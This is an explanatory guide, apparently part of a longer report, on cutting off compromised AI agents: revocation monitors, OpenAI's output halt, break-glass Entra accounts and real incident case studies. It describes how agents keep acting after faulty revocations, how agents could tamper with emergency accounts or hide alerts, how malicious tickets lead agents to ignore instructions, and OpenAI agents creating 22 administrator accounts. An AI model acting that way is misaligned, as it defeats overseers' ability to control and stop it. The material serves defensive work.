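A sender can easily mistake the third or fourth stage for the end. The researchers tested this on 16 cloud servers with two receivers, each passing revocations to four gateways. In the faulty runs, they blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways had not received the revocations and let through 112 of 225 test calls. Each of those 112 calls changed a file or a database record. All 30 repetitions gave the same result, as did a second installation. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

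The 49.8% share comes from the design, which assigned 112 calls to those four gateways. It shows what such a fault allows but doesn't measure how often one occurs.

The researchers also gave a live agent ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. When delivery worked, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls over 20 runs, which produced 145 changes. The agent mostly gave up soon after its first refusals. However, it ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might try longer or look for another route.

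The paper's remedy is a monitor that collects evidence from the gateways and directly from the files and databases. It reports that a revocation is complete only if every listed gateway has confirmed it, the monitor has a result for every expected call, the observation period has ended and nothing got through. A late confirmation doesn't erase an earlier failure. Liu, Yu and Zhang argue that every monitor needs this evidence, because two revocations can look identical until the receiver stores them, after which one reaches every gateway and the other does not. A monitor that stops collecting evidence at that point has to report the same result for both.

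Only one of the eight test cases was complete. Treating storage as completion gave seven false reports of success, treating the gateways' confirmations as completion gave five, and the full monitor gave none. The researchers wrote these cases for their own monitor, so independent tests could find cases it gets wrong.

The three designs solve different parts of the problem, and a company would need something like all of them.

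| Design | What it decides | What the company needs first | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | Which agents should lose access | A signed record of every delegation | The answer may never reach a service that has to act on it |
| Monitor by Liu, Yu and Zhang | Whether the gateways enforced a revocation | Confirmations from every gateway and separate records of changes | An agent may use an unlisted gateway, or act after the observation period |
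| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Whether a retired approval can still cause an action | A barrier at every service and a record of every message | An action may take a route that nobody listed |

All three are research prototypes. Zhu and Wang's design requires the most from outside companies, since a payment provider would have to check before each payment whether the approval had been retired. The monitor is probably the easiest to adopt, because a company can run it on gateways it already controls.

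### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, reports that the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system that does this, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects all research work that runs models, including the training and testing of agents.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from saved results of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI aims to remove it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

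A halt, like deleting the model-provider key, leaves the agent without further steps to follow. Responders can do it in one place, however many credentials the agent holds. A company could build a similar halt by sending its agents' model calls through its broker, which would refuse calls from any agent that responders have stopped.

The 35 seconds it takes to halt an agent start when a person or system decides to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem. An agent making ten requests a second could send 350 more before its output stops.

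Halting a model's output does not stop or undo what the model has already started. A command running on another machine can finish, and a queued job can run later. Credentials the agent has copied or created also remain valid, so a halt would not have removed the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents made in July.

The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's customer products run on separate systems with their own shutdown arrangements. Customers therefore cannot use the 35-second figure to judge how quickly OpenAI could stop their agents, and they have to be able to stop the agents' tools themselves.

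### The two sub-agents and the refund

The company with the support agent has none of these designs, so its responders have to do the same work by hand. At 21:00 they set the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to the support agent and both sub-agents. The sub-agents' tokens are valid for 15 minutes, so all of them will expire by 21:15.

The refund sub-agent could schedule many more refunds in those 15 minutes, so the payment team immediately blocks the identifiers of both the sub-agent and the support agent, for new requests and queued refunds. This block is the company's version of a barrier. It works only if the payment system checks identifiers again before it pays, so the team tests it with a one-cent refund to one of the company's own accounts. If the system doesn't check again, the team has to put each refund on hold individually.

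The team then searches the queue for everything that either agent requested and finds the $240 refund. A finance employee reads the original ticket. If the customer is owed the money, the employee approves a new refund for the same amount under finance's authority, and the payment team cancels the agent's refund so that the customer isn't paid twice. If not, the team cancels the refund and asks the provider to release the reserved money. It also disables the nightly retry job, which might otherwise treat the cancelled refund as a failed one and try again.

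To find requests in transit, the team compares the individual refund numbers in the sub-agent's log with those in the payment system. Comparing totals is not enough, because one missing refund and one duplicate would leave the totals equal. If the log shows 61 refunds and the payment system has only 60 of them, someone has to find the last one. Until then, the refund sub-agent's result is "unknown", even though its process has stopped and its token has expired.

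The ticket-search sub-agent only reads, so it leaves less behind. If a thief with a stolen token caused the incident and the sub-agent's logs look normal, the responders can withdraw the support agent's delegation and let the quality team's review agent keep using the sub-agent. If a ticket caused the incident, they suspend the sub-agent for everyone and warn the quality team. In both cases, they check whether the sub-agent has set up any saved searches or exports that run on a schedule.

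The remaining agent is at the payment company, where the refund sub-agent asked it to check customers' bank details. The responders send a cancellation and receive the reply "cancelled" at 21:04. They still have to ask the payment company whether its agent had started anything, whether it holds a token that is still valid after 21:15, and whether it will send a callback when it finishes. If nobody there answers before 23:00, the responders' company can reject callbacks from that agent and ask its own bank to hold outgoing refunds overnight, which would delay finance's refunds too.

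## Designing break-glass access for people

Every step so far depends on responders being able to sign in. When they cannot, they need break-glass access. The company also needs an emergency way to stop its agents when the usual controls fail, and it can safely give many more people the power to stop agents than it can give break-glass access.

### Why more people can hold the power to stop agents

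A person who signs in to Entra with an emergency account can create accounts, change permissions and switch off alerts across the whole company. If the wrong person has this access for ten minutes, investigators may never be sure they have found every change. Someone who can only suspend the support agent can delay replies to customers, but suspension exposes no data and creates no credentials, and a responder can undo it in minutes.

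Stopping an agent is also more urgent. The first person to notice trouble may be a support clerk who sees odd replies going out, and the agent keeps working while the clerk looks for an administrator. Once the clerk has stopped the agent, the responders have more time to fetch two people and open a safe.

Fewer people should be able to restore an agent than to disable it, because restoring it too early can make stolen tokens work again. In Entra, for example, an agent's sponsor can disable the agent but cannot re-enable it.

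Giving many people the power to suspend an agent leaves that power open to abuse. A resentful employee could suspend the agent every evening, or a caller could talk a clerk into doing it. Suppose 20 people can suspend the support agent and each does so wrongly once in five years. That makes four false stops a year, which cost $2,400 at the earlier figure of $600 for a brief suspension. Stopping a real theft half an hour sooner saves $25,000, so giving 20 people this power pays for itself if it does this about once in ten years.

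That estimate does not account for attackers who choose when to act. If another of the company's agents blocked suspicious refunds, a thief would gain a great deal from an hour without it. Only responders should be able to stop an agent like that, and the company should hold refunds while it is off. The clerks' button should only suspend the support agent, record who pressed it and alert the responder on duty. The head of security still decides whether to stop all the agents at once.

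### Two accounts that share as little as possible

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts and lists situations that call for one: a phone network fails and administrators cannot receive sign-in codes, the only person with full rights leaves the organization, or every administrator's rights need approval to become active and nobody has the active rights to give it.

One emergency account is too few, because a key can get lost or a custodian may be abroad. Jisc, which provides IT services to British universities and colleges, advises no more than three, since each extra account gives attackers another target.

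A second account is most useful if it would fail for different reasons from the first. If each account has a 5% chance of failing in an emergency and the failures are independent, both will fail in 0.25% of emergencies, or one in 400. If there is also a 2% chance that one faulty sign-in rule blocks both accounts, a complete lockout is at least eight times as likely.

Emergency accounts should exist in Entra itself. Many companies use federation, in which Entra sends employees to another system to prove who they are, and nobody can sign in that way while that system is down. Microsoft advises using cloud-only accounts under the company's onmicrosoft.com address, which do not depend on the other system. It also advises keeping emergency access to a company's own servers separate from emergency access to its cloud services, so that neither relies on the other.

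Facebook lost its normal and emergency access routes at the same time on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command disconnected the network that linked its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM found it alarming that such a tool could be a single point of failure. The company's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then became unreachable although they were still running.

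Facebook (2021) reports that during its October 2021 outage, engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees also lost email and could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, put the outage at more than seven hours.

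BTW Media notes that the main account of the causes comes from Facebook itself, not an independent investigation. The outage involved no stolen credentials, but the same thing could happen to a company if its emergency key is behind a door with a networked lock, or its instructions are on a website that requires a normal sign-in. The instructions and the custodians' phone numbers should be on paper, and the safe should open without a network connection.

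### Full permissions, with few sign-in rules

Microsoft advises giving emergency accounts the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra, and making it permanently active. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, gives the same advice in *Enterprise users*, part of its Blueprint for Secure Cloud. A narrower role would limit the harm from a stolen key, but nobody can predict which setting the responders will have to repair, so other measures have to compensate for the risk.

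The accounts also need exemptions from many of the company's own sign-in rules. If a Conditional Access policy admits only approved laptops, for example, a mistake in the list would lock out everyone. Microsoft advises putting the emergency accounts in their own group and excluding that group from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Policies in report-only mode need no exclusion. ASD's *Break glass account setup* also puts both accounts in exclusion groups.

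Jisc suggests restricting emergency sign-ins to trusted network addresses or countries where feasible. This would block a thief who signs in from elsewhere, but it would also lock out responders who had to connect from a hotel because the office network was down. Microsoft's advice is better for an account meant to work when other things have failed.

Jisc also recommends names that hide the accounts' purpose, whereas ASD's example accounts are named "Break Glass 1" and "Break Glass 2". An ordinary-looking name does no harm but offers little protection, because an intruder who can read the exclusion group will find the accounts anyway.

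Routine clean-up can disable an emergency account before anyone needs it. ASD tells organisations to disable accounts after more than 45 days without a sign-in, and a well-managed emergency account can go unused for that long. The logic ASD recommends for the clean-up script skips emergency accounts.

### Why emergency accounts now need multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. For years, the usual advice was to exempt emergency accounts from MFA, because administrators worried that the phone or the code service would be unavailable in an emergency. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, describes the older recommendation as two cloud-only Global Administrator accounts with no MFA and no Conditional Access policies.

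Microsoft has since made MFA compulsory for administrative work, in stages:

| Start | Where MFA is compulsory |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Azure portal and the Entra and Intune admin centers |
| February 2025 | The Microsoft 365 admin center |
| October 2025 | Azure's command-line tools, mobile app and programming interfaces, for any action that creates, changes or deletes something |

These dates mark the start of gradual rollouts. Microsoft (2026) announced enforcement for all users of the Microsoft 365 admin center from 9 February 2026, and customers could postpone the last stage until 1 July 2026 at the latest. Microsoft states that the requirement covers emergency accounts, that older exclusions no longer apply and that nobody can opt out. After the last stage has begun, a customer can ask Microsoft to lift it temporarily. Only a Global Administrator can make the request, so a customer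 whose Global Administrators are all locked out cannot use this option.

An emergency account can therefore be exempt from all the company's own rules and still have to meet Microsoft's MFA requirement. As of July 2026, ASD's guidance did not reflect this. Its table of settings excluded both emergency accounts from MFA, while its list of minimum requirements excluded at least one. These exclusions no longer work in the public cloud for the tools in the table above, though Microsoft does not enforce the requirement in its separate clouds for the US government and some other countries.

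Microsoft says that users without a second factor should not be locked out but may have to set one up. A company that has only a password on paper for its break-glass account could discover this during an incident. The responders would lose time setting up the second factor, and a thief who had found the paper might be able to register a device before they did.

Microsoft recommends a passkey based on the FIDO2 standard, or a certificate if the company already has a system for issuing them. A FIDO2 security key is a small device that uses a stored secret key to answer a challenge from the sign-in page. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake page cannot collect a response that would work on the real one. It also needs no phone signal, which addresses the concern behind the old exemption.

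Emergency accounts should use a different sign-in method from administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally approve sign-ins in a phone app, the emergency accounts can use security keys, which a fault in the app will not affect. Jisc advises registering more than one sign-in method, so each emergency account should have a spare key.

### Storage and two-person release

Microsoft recommends storing emergency credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. ASD tells organisations to write the account details on paper, split them into two or three parts and put the parts in different safes. One person can then use the account alone only if they can open all the safes.

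A company can require two people to use a break-glass account by locking its security key in one safe and the key's PIN in another. No one must be able to open both safes, because that person could take over the account alone. The two people should stay together while they use the account. One can sign in while the other reads the instructions aloud and writes down each change.

This protects against a dishonest employee, but makes it more likely that nobody can get in. Suppose the company can reach each custodian, and get them to the safe, within half an hour 80% of the time. The chance of getting both the key and the PIN in that time depends on how many people can open each safe:

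| People who can open each safe | Chance of getting both the key and the PIN |
|---|---|
| One | 64% |
| Two | 92% |
| Three | 98% |

With two people per safe, for instance, each safe stays shut only if both are unavailable, which happens 4% of the time. Both safes can therefore be opened about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). This assumes that custodians are unavailable independently of each other, which will not be true on a public holiday. Adding a third person makes the emergency route more reliable but gives the company one more employee to trust and replace.

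Microsoft also allows a company to create separate emergency accounts for individual administrators. The log then shows who acted, and administrators can work from home, but each can use full permissions alone. With a shared account, the log shows only the account's name, so the two people using the account need to record which of them was at the keyboard.

Responders also need a secure computer. Microsoft requires a designated, secure workstation for emergency accounts, because an intruder on an ordinary laptop could take over the session as soon as the responders signed in. The workstation should have two ways to reach the internet, such as the office network and a mobile connection.

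### Alerts, time limits and replacement

Every use of an emergency account should alert someone other than the person using it. In Microsoft's example, a program searches the sign-in log for the accounts' identifiers and sends an email and a text message if it finds any. The search interval is configurable and should be only a few minutes, because an hourly search could give a thief almost an hour's start.

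If the alert on a break-glass account is broken, the result looks the same as if nobody had used the account. For a similar emergency design, Merill's *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* recommends a separate system that regularly checks that the monitoring is working and raises its own alert if the monitoring stops. That system should be outside Entra so that a thief with Global Administrator rights could not easily switch it off.

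After each alert, Microsoft wants a review of whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. A hospital trial suggests that a quick response can change behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* covers 444 employees at a large academic medical center whom monitoring software had flagged in 2018 for opening patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 that night and sent the other 225 nothing. The paper reports that the warning was 95% effective at preventing repeat offences. The employees had not used an emergency override, and a warning would not deter a determined thief, but it could discourage an administrator from using the emergency account for convenience.

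The account's role has to be permanently active to work in an emergency, so the time limit has to apply to each use. The company could allow four hours, after which another administrator ends the account's sessions unless the incident lead has extended the time in writing. Emergency access to a patient's record in Australia's national system lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. That may suit treating one patient, but it is far too long for control of a whole company's accounts.

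Practical 365 advises resetting all emergency credentials once the emergency is over. A password needs replacing because somebody has now seen it. The secret in a security key normally never leaves the device, so the company can keep the key if the custodians held it throughout, but should change the PIN. The company should also look for sign-in methods added during the emergency. If a key needs replacing, the company should register and test the new one before removing the old one.

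### Finding a broken key before the emergency

According to Practical 365, the most common failure of emergency access is lack of testing. Organisations lock the credentials away, then discover in an emergency that the account is disabled, expired or wrongly set up. This claim is based on a consultant's experience and has no figures to support it, but such faults are easy to create and nobody notices them in daily work.

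Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after changes of staff or subscription. Jisc suggests every 30 to 90 days, and Practical 365 suggests twice a year. If a key is equally likely to break on any day, a fault stays hidden for an average of 45 days with tests every 90 days, and for about three months with tests twice a year. Conditional Access policies may change every week, so the company should also test an emergency account whenever it changes a policy that could affect sign-in.

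The test has to include a small administrative change. Azure's command-line tools let someone sign in and read settings without MFA but block any changes, so a tester who only read settings would wrongly conclude that the account worked. The tester should also warn the people who monitor alerts before the test, then check that the alert arrived.

### When emergency access becomes routine

Many hospital staff can override access rules, and few people check the overrides. Doctors sometimes need records that the rules would deny them, because illness is hard to predict. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. Many record systems therefore let staff override the rules if they give a reason.

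Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Nobody could realistically have checked the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which about 45% of users had used overrides, opening about half of 100,000 patients' records. Going by these second-hand figures, overrides were a normal way of working.

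Overrides can also be unnecessary even when they are rare. Australia's My Health Record system lets patients restrict who sees their records, and lets health workers override the restrictions when someone's life or health is seriously threatened. The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, when they made up about 0.1% of all access. Only 8.2% of overrides involved a record with restrictions, so the rest had nothing to override.

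The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation each time. Some organisations did not reply, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

Health workers used the override 6,557 times in 2022. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used it at least once that year, and 272 replied. Of the 222 that answered a question about their use in 2022, 65% said they had not used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed access logs. Written policies did not help much. Of the 89 organisations whose policy covered keeping records of overrides, almost half kept none.

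The OAIC selected organisations partly for their heavy use and left out public hospitals, so its percentages are not national averages. A hospital override is also much weaker than a Global Administrator account, because it opens only one patient's record. Companies should not expect the same rates of misuse, but frequent legitimate use would also make their suspicious alerts harder to spot. Two accounts tested four times a year produce eight expected alerts. If an administrator also used one of them every week, there would be about 60, and a thief's sign-in could easily be mistaken for the administrator's.

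Routine use of break-glass access usually means that someone lacks a permission they need. Røstad and Edsberg found that when staff gave informative reasons for overrides, those reasons were a good starting point for finding ways to meet the same needs without overrides. If the cloud team has twice used the emergency account to repair the same setting, the company should give the team a narrow permission for that setting.

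### Keeping agents away from emergency access

An agent cannot open a safe that holds an emergency credential, but it may be able to change the settings that the emergency account depends on. Given the incidents at Hugging Face and OpenAI, the company should assume that an agent will find any emergency credential stored where it can search and any setting it has permission to change.

| Risk | How it could happen | Prevention |
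|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the PIN or password | Someone saved a copy in a chat or shared folder | Keep the only copies on paper |
| An agent acts in an emergency session | An AI assistant runs on the responder's laptop | Use a workstation with no agents on it |
| An agent disables the account | It has the job of removing unused accounts | Deny it permission to change emergency accounts |
| An agent changes the exclusion group | It manages group membership for new employees | Let only a few named people edit this group |
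| An agent hides the alert | It sorts alerts and closes apparent duplicates | Send the alert straight to people as well |

Instructions are not enough to enforce any of these restrictions, because a malicious ticket can cause an agent to ignore them. The company has to enforce them through permissions, which a ticket cannot grant. The permissions also have to block indirect routes. An agent that cannot edit the exclusion group may be able to edit the policy that refers to it, or reset the password of a person who can edit the group. The company should send an alert when anyone changes the group, the policies, the alert rules or the accounts' sign-in methods.

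Responders' own tools may also be agents, so the Entra policy that blocks all agents could stop an assistant that searches logs or a program that forwards alerts when people need them. A company that plans to analyse its logs with AI, as Hugging Face did, could lose its main investigation tool by switching on the block.

Report-only mode shows which tools the policy would stop. A program that forwards alerts doesn't need to be an agent because it follows fixed steps, so the company can run it under an ordinary service principal, which this policy does not cover. An AI assistant for investigations can run in a separate system with read-only access to copies of the logs. Exempting an agent from the block is simpler, but an intruder who controlled that agent could keep operating through it, so any exemption should cover only one named agent that cannot change anything.

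The policy that stops people from signing in to agents could also lock out the entire company, including whoever switched it on, if an administrator selects every application by mistake. The emergency accounts need to be on the policy's exclusion list before that happens.

### Should a service principal be a second way in?

Some administrators want an emergency route that does not involve a user account. They would give a service principal the Global Administrator role and lock its credential away, mainly because Conditional Access policies for users and Microsoft's MFA requirement do not apply to service principals.

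Merill, who works for Microsoft but was giving a personal opinion, polled followers on LinkedIn and X about the idea. Of 817 votes, 165 (20.2%) were "yes", 327 (40.0%) "no" and 325 (39.8%) "maybe". Merill combines "no" and "maybe" to conclude that nearly 80% were opposed or hesitant, but it is equally true that 60% did not vote "no". The voters were self-selected, and some may have voted on both sites. The poll shows that administrators disagree but doesn't measure which design is safer.

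Supporters have practical reasons for their view. Two people who commented on the poll had used application permissions to get back into tenants whose users were locked out. Recovery through Microsoft support is slow because staff have to make sure that the person asking is not a thief, and a small customer with no contract or payment card on file may have no way to prove ownership. Companies that manage hundreds of customers' tenants would also find one application easier to handle than hundreds of security keys.

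Opponents point out that a service principal cannot perform MFA as a person does, and that many organisations already manage application credentials poorly. A service principal also lacks the protection of Entra's restricted administrative units, which limit who can manage the user accounts placed in them.

People with either of two lesser roles, Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator, can add credentials to service principals. An intruder who took over one of their accounts could add a new credential to the emergency service principal and gain Global Administrator rights without opening the safe.

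This risk is decisive for the company with the support agent, because its responders need the Cloud Application Administrator role to deactivate older agents. Each responder would also gain a hidden way to take full control. An agent that manages applications could take control the same way.

Merill leans towards "yes" for free and development tenants, which are hard to recover, and "maybe" for large customers with their own contacts at Microsoft. Merill would keep the private key on a hardware device, raise an alert at every sign-in and monitor the alerts separately. These precautions protect the original credential but do not stop an application administrator from adding another. A business with two well-tested user accounts gains little from the extra route, but a one-person company with a single tenant and no agents might reasonably choose to have it.

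### Emergency access for the support agent's company

The company gives the clerks' shift leaders a button that suspends the support agent, and keeps everything else in few hands:

| Part | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Two cloud-only accounts in Entra, A and B, with permanent Global Administrator rights |
| Sign-in | Two security keys for each account; administrators use a phone app for everyday work |
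| Storage | Account A at head office and account B at a second office, with the keys and the PIN in separate safes at each |
| Release | One custodian for the keys and another for the PIN; two people can open each safe |
| Alerts | A search every five minutes, with text messages to the head of security and the responder on duty |
| Time limit | Four hours, unless the incident lead extends it |
| After use | End all sessions, change the PIN, check for added sign-in methods |
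| Tests | Every 90 days, and after any change to sign-in policies |

If each office keeps a complete set, two people can act without travelling between offices, and a fire at one office leaves the other set intact. By the earlier estimate, each office can produce a working key and PIN within half an hour 92% of the time. If the offices fail independently, at least one can do so more than 99% of the time.

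Entra accounts do not give access to every system. Microsoft notes that most organisations also need emergency access to their own servers and to other companies' services. The company therefore keeps an emergency user that signs in directly to its AWS management account, a second owner for its code on GitHub, and a second administrator at the model provider.

Suppose the support agent begins sending customers' details to strangers at 01:55 on a Sunday. The shift leader suspends it. The responder on duty fears that other agents are affected and gets the head of security's approval to block them all, but makes a mistake in a policy, and by 02:10 no administrator can sign in. The team then follows its printed instructions:

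1. The responder phones the custodians for account A. Neither person with access to the PIN safe answers, so the responder tries the second office and reaches two custodians for account B.
2. At 02:40 the custodians open their safes and write down the time, the reason and their names.
3. They sign in from the reserved workstation. The head of security gets a text message within a few minutes and phones to check that the use is genuine.
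4. They return the faulty policy to report-only mode and confirm that an ordinary administrator can sign in. They change nothing else, and the administrator corrects the policy and switches it back on.
5. They sign out. The administrator ends the account's remaining sessions, and the custodians change the PIN and lock everything away again.
6. On Monday, someone who took no part compares the logs with the written record.

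The support agent was already suspended during the roughly 45 minutes this took, but any other affected agents could have kept using tokens they already had. Both emergency accounts also depend on Entra, so neither would work if Entra were down, and a stop button that required an Entra sign-in would fail too. The company therefore connects the shift leaders' button to its credential broker, with a separate sign-in. The responders on duty have a second button there to pause every agent's requests if the head of security orders it.

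## Confirming that access has ended, restoring service and rehearsing

After cutting off the support agent, the responders have to check that its access has ended by trying the old credentials, searching the services' logs and comparing the results with the inventory. An issuer's confirmation is not enough, since a reply such as 204 in Parecki's draft means only that revocation has begun.

### Trying the old credentials

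The most direct test is to use each old credential and see whether the service refuses it. The tester can do this safely in five steps:

1. Take the credential from the copy kept as evidence, on a machine that no agent can reach, and never paste it into a chat or ticket.
2. Choose a request that does no harm if it succeeds, such as reading an empty test record.
3. Send that request with a valid test credential first. If this fails too, a network fault or firewall may be to blame, and a refusal would prove nothing about the revocation.
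4. Send it with the old credential, and write down the time and network address so that investigators don't mistake the test for the intruder.
5. Repeat it from other places, both through the credential broker and directly.

AWS tells a session which account it belongs to even when a policy denies that session everything, so testing with that request would wrongly suggest that access hasn't ended. If a refresh token still works, testing it produces a new access token, which the tester then has to revoke. For the cloud role, the tester should try both using an old session and starting a new one.

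When a revocation spreads gradually, a single refusal is weak evidence that access has ended. Leon measured a 22% success rate from Asia for deleted Google keys. At that rate, one test has a 78% chance of being refused even though the key still works. Ten tests in a row would all be refused about 8% of the time, and twenty about 0.7% of the time. As a rough guide, *n* refusals with no acceptances give 95% confidence that the service accepts fewer than 3/*n* of requests, which is 5% for 60 refusals.

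This assumes that each request has the same independent chance of success. Requests from one office may keep reaching the same server, so 20 tests from each of three places are better than 60 from one. The team should also repeat the tests after the longest known delay, which is half an hour for an older Google key.

### Searching for accepted requests and new credentials

The team also has to search each service's own log for requests it accepted after the revocation order. The search should cover the agent's identifier, each credential's identifier and the two sub-agents. Refused requests are less informative. Leon found that Google's console groups requests made with any deleted key under one label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so a refused request there could come from a thief or from a forgotten program using a different key deleted last week. Google also lets customers restore deleted keys, so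 the team should check that nobody has restored one.

Next, the team looks for anything the agent created or changed: accounts, keys, sign-in methods, scheduled jobs, forwarding rules and permissions. It should search by who created each item and when, because an intruder can choose an ordinary-looking name. The search has to start from the earliest time the intruder could have had access, which may be long before the alert. If the team finds a new account, it searches for whatever that account created, and continues until a search turns up nothing new.

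Finally, someone goes through the inventory and writes a result beside every credential, including those that people believe nobody uses.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an old credential | The service refused it, at that time and from that place | Whether another server still accepts it, or whether other credentials work |
| Searching for accepted requests | The log has none after the order | Whether a thief has a working credential and is waiting, or whether the log is complete |
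| Searching for new accounts and keys | The systems searched contain none that the agent made | Whether one exists in a system nobody searched |
| Comparing with the inventory | Every listed credential has a result | Whether the list left something out |

When evidence is missing because a test could not run, a log has a gap or an outside company has not replied, the correct report is "unknown", as in Zhu and Wang's protocol. The report should give a reason, an owner and a time for the next check. For example: "At 22:10, the database, cloud and repository rejected the old credentials when we tried them from three places. We do not know whether the payment company's agent still has a token. The payment team will ask the company again at 22:40."

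Managers may find this unsatisfying, but it tells them what to keep blocked in the meantime.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, learned in 2023 how much harm a small gap can do. An intruder who had broken into Okta, Cloudflare's sign-in supplier, used a stolen token to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October. In a post soon afterwards, Cloudflare wrote that its team had identified "the complete scope of compromise".

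*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials stolen through Okta but missed one service token and three service accounts, so access had not ended. Staff wrongly believed that these credentials were unused. That was a poor reason to leave them in place, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing.

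The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and entered the company's internal wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November the intruder used one of the service accounts to create a user that looked like an ordinary employee, as a way back in if Cloudflare removed the service account. On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a remote-access tool, then viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them onto the compromised server. The intruder also read tickets about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

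An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the service account at 16:35 and found the invented employee at 17:23. But the last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the team disabled the service account, and the team removed Sliver at 11:59. If responders had tested only the service account at 16:36, they would have been refused access while two other routes remained open.

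The four missed credentials led Cloudflare to replace more than 5,000 production credentials. It also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It returned equipment from a new data centre in Brazil to the manufacturers, who found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. This work occupied a large part of the technical staff from 27 November to 5 January. Prince and colleagues report that the intruder reached no customer data, and that an independent investigation by the security company CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Nobody can tell whether the larger rotation prevented another intrusion.

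### Closing a service or replacing credentials while it runs

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces and banks, shut down most of its products for days after it was attacked in autumn 2026. 1Password, which makes a password manager, was also attacked that autumn but kept its service running.

Chainalysis (2026) announced on 30 October that an outsider using "offensive agentic techniques" had entered its systems, and that it had so far found no evidence of access to credentials or session tokens. Martin (2026), in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques*, reported that by 4 November the company knew the attacker had obtained "live tokens" and password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) for all its users. An intruder also appeared to have entered some customers' accounts on KYT, the company's service for checking transactions.

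On 2 November, Chainalysis took its Reactor investigation tool and a data service offline as a precaution. On 4 November, it emailed some customers asking them to reset their passwords. Forty minutes later, it took KYT, its other screening products and the login page offline because of abnormal activity. Without a login page, nobody could reset their password. A company that may need to replace thousands of customers' passwords should have a reset page that works while everything else is offline.

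Reopening took longer. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that customers had to supply trusted network addresses, then reset their passwords and replace their API keys. The address list gave some protection against any stolen token that still worked, because a thief would have to send requests from the customer's own network. TechRadar's *Chainalysis admits all users affected in major data breach* describes a partial return by 6 November, with the company monitoring each phase. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Customers Face New Steps as Data Solutions Returns* (2026) says Reactor, KYT and address screening returned on 7 November and the data service on 10 November, so customers went without these products for three to eight days.

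Pingoru's *Reactor and KYT Access Issues* (2026) lists several problems during the return of service: trouble with password resets on 8 November, critical disruptions on 11 and 12 November, and sign-in errors on 14 November. The causes are not public and may be unrelated to the attack. After a large rotation, a service that correctly refuses old keys produces the same error codes as one that wrongly refuses new keys, so support staff need a way to tell the two cases apart.

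An attacker took over a 1Password employee's GitHub account and used it to push malicious code into the company's services (1Password, 2026). 1Password began investigating on 19 November. It disabled the account, revoked the stolen token, removed the access that the attacker had created and restored clean versions of the affected service. By 25 November its apps and services were working normally, and customers did not have to change anything.

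1Password's notice doesn't make clear whether the company has finished rotating its internal credentials, which customers need to know. The summary says the company has "triggered a rotation", which means only that it ordered one, while a later list says it has "rotated or revoked" all the credentials that the attacker may have seen.

The two companies faced different problems, so these cases do not show that one method is better. The credentials exposed at Chainalysis belonged to its customers, and the company suspected that someone was already using some of them. 1Password could replace its exposed credentials itself, and the keys to customers' vaults were never on its servers. Closing a service makes sense when a company cannot tell customers from thieves and cannot quickly end every session. A company that has blocked the intruder's way in and controls the exposed credentials can usually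 replace them while the service runs.

The support agent's company is closer to 1Password's position. It can stop the agent, leave the website open and have staff answer tickets while it replaces the credentials.

### When an intruder can read the rotation tool

Rotation works only if the new secret reaches just the programs that need it. An intruder who can read the system that stores or distributes secrets will get each replacement too.

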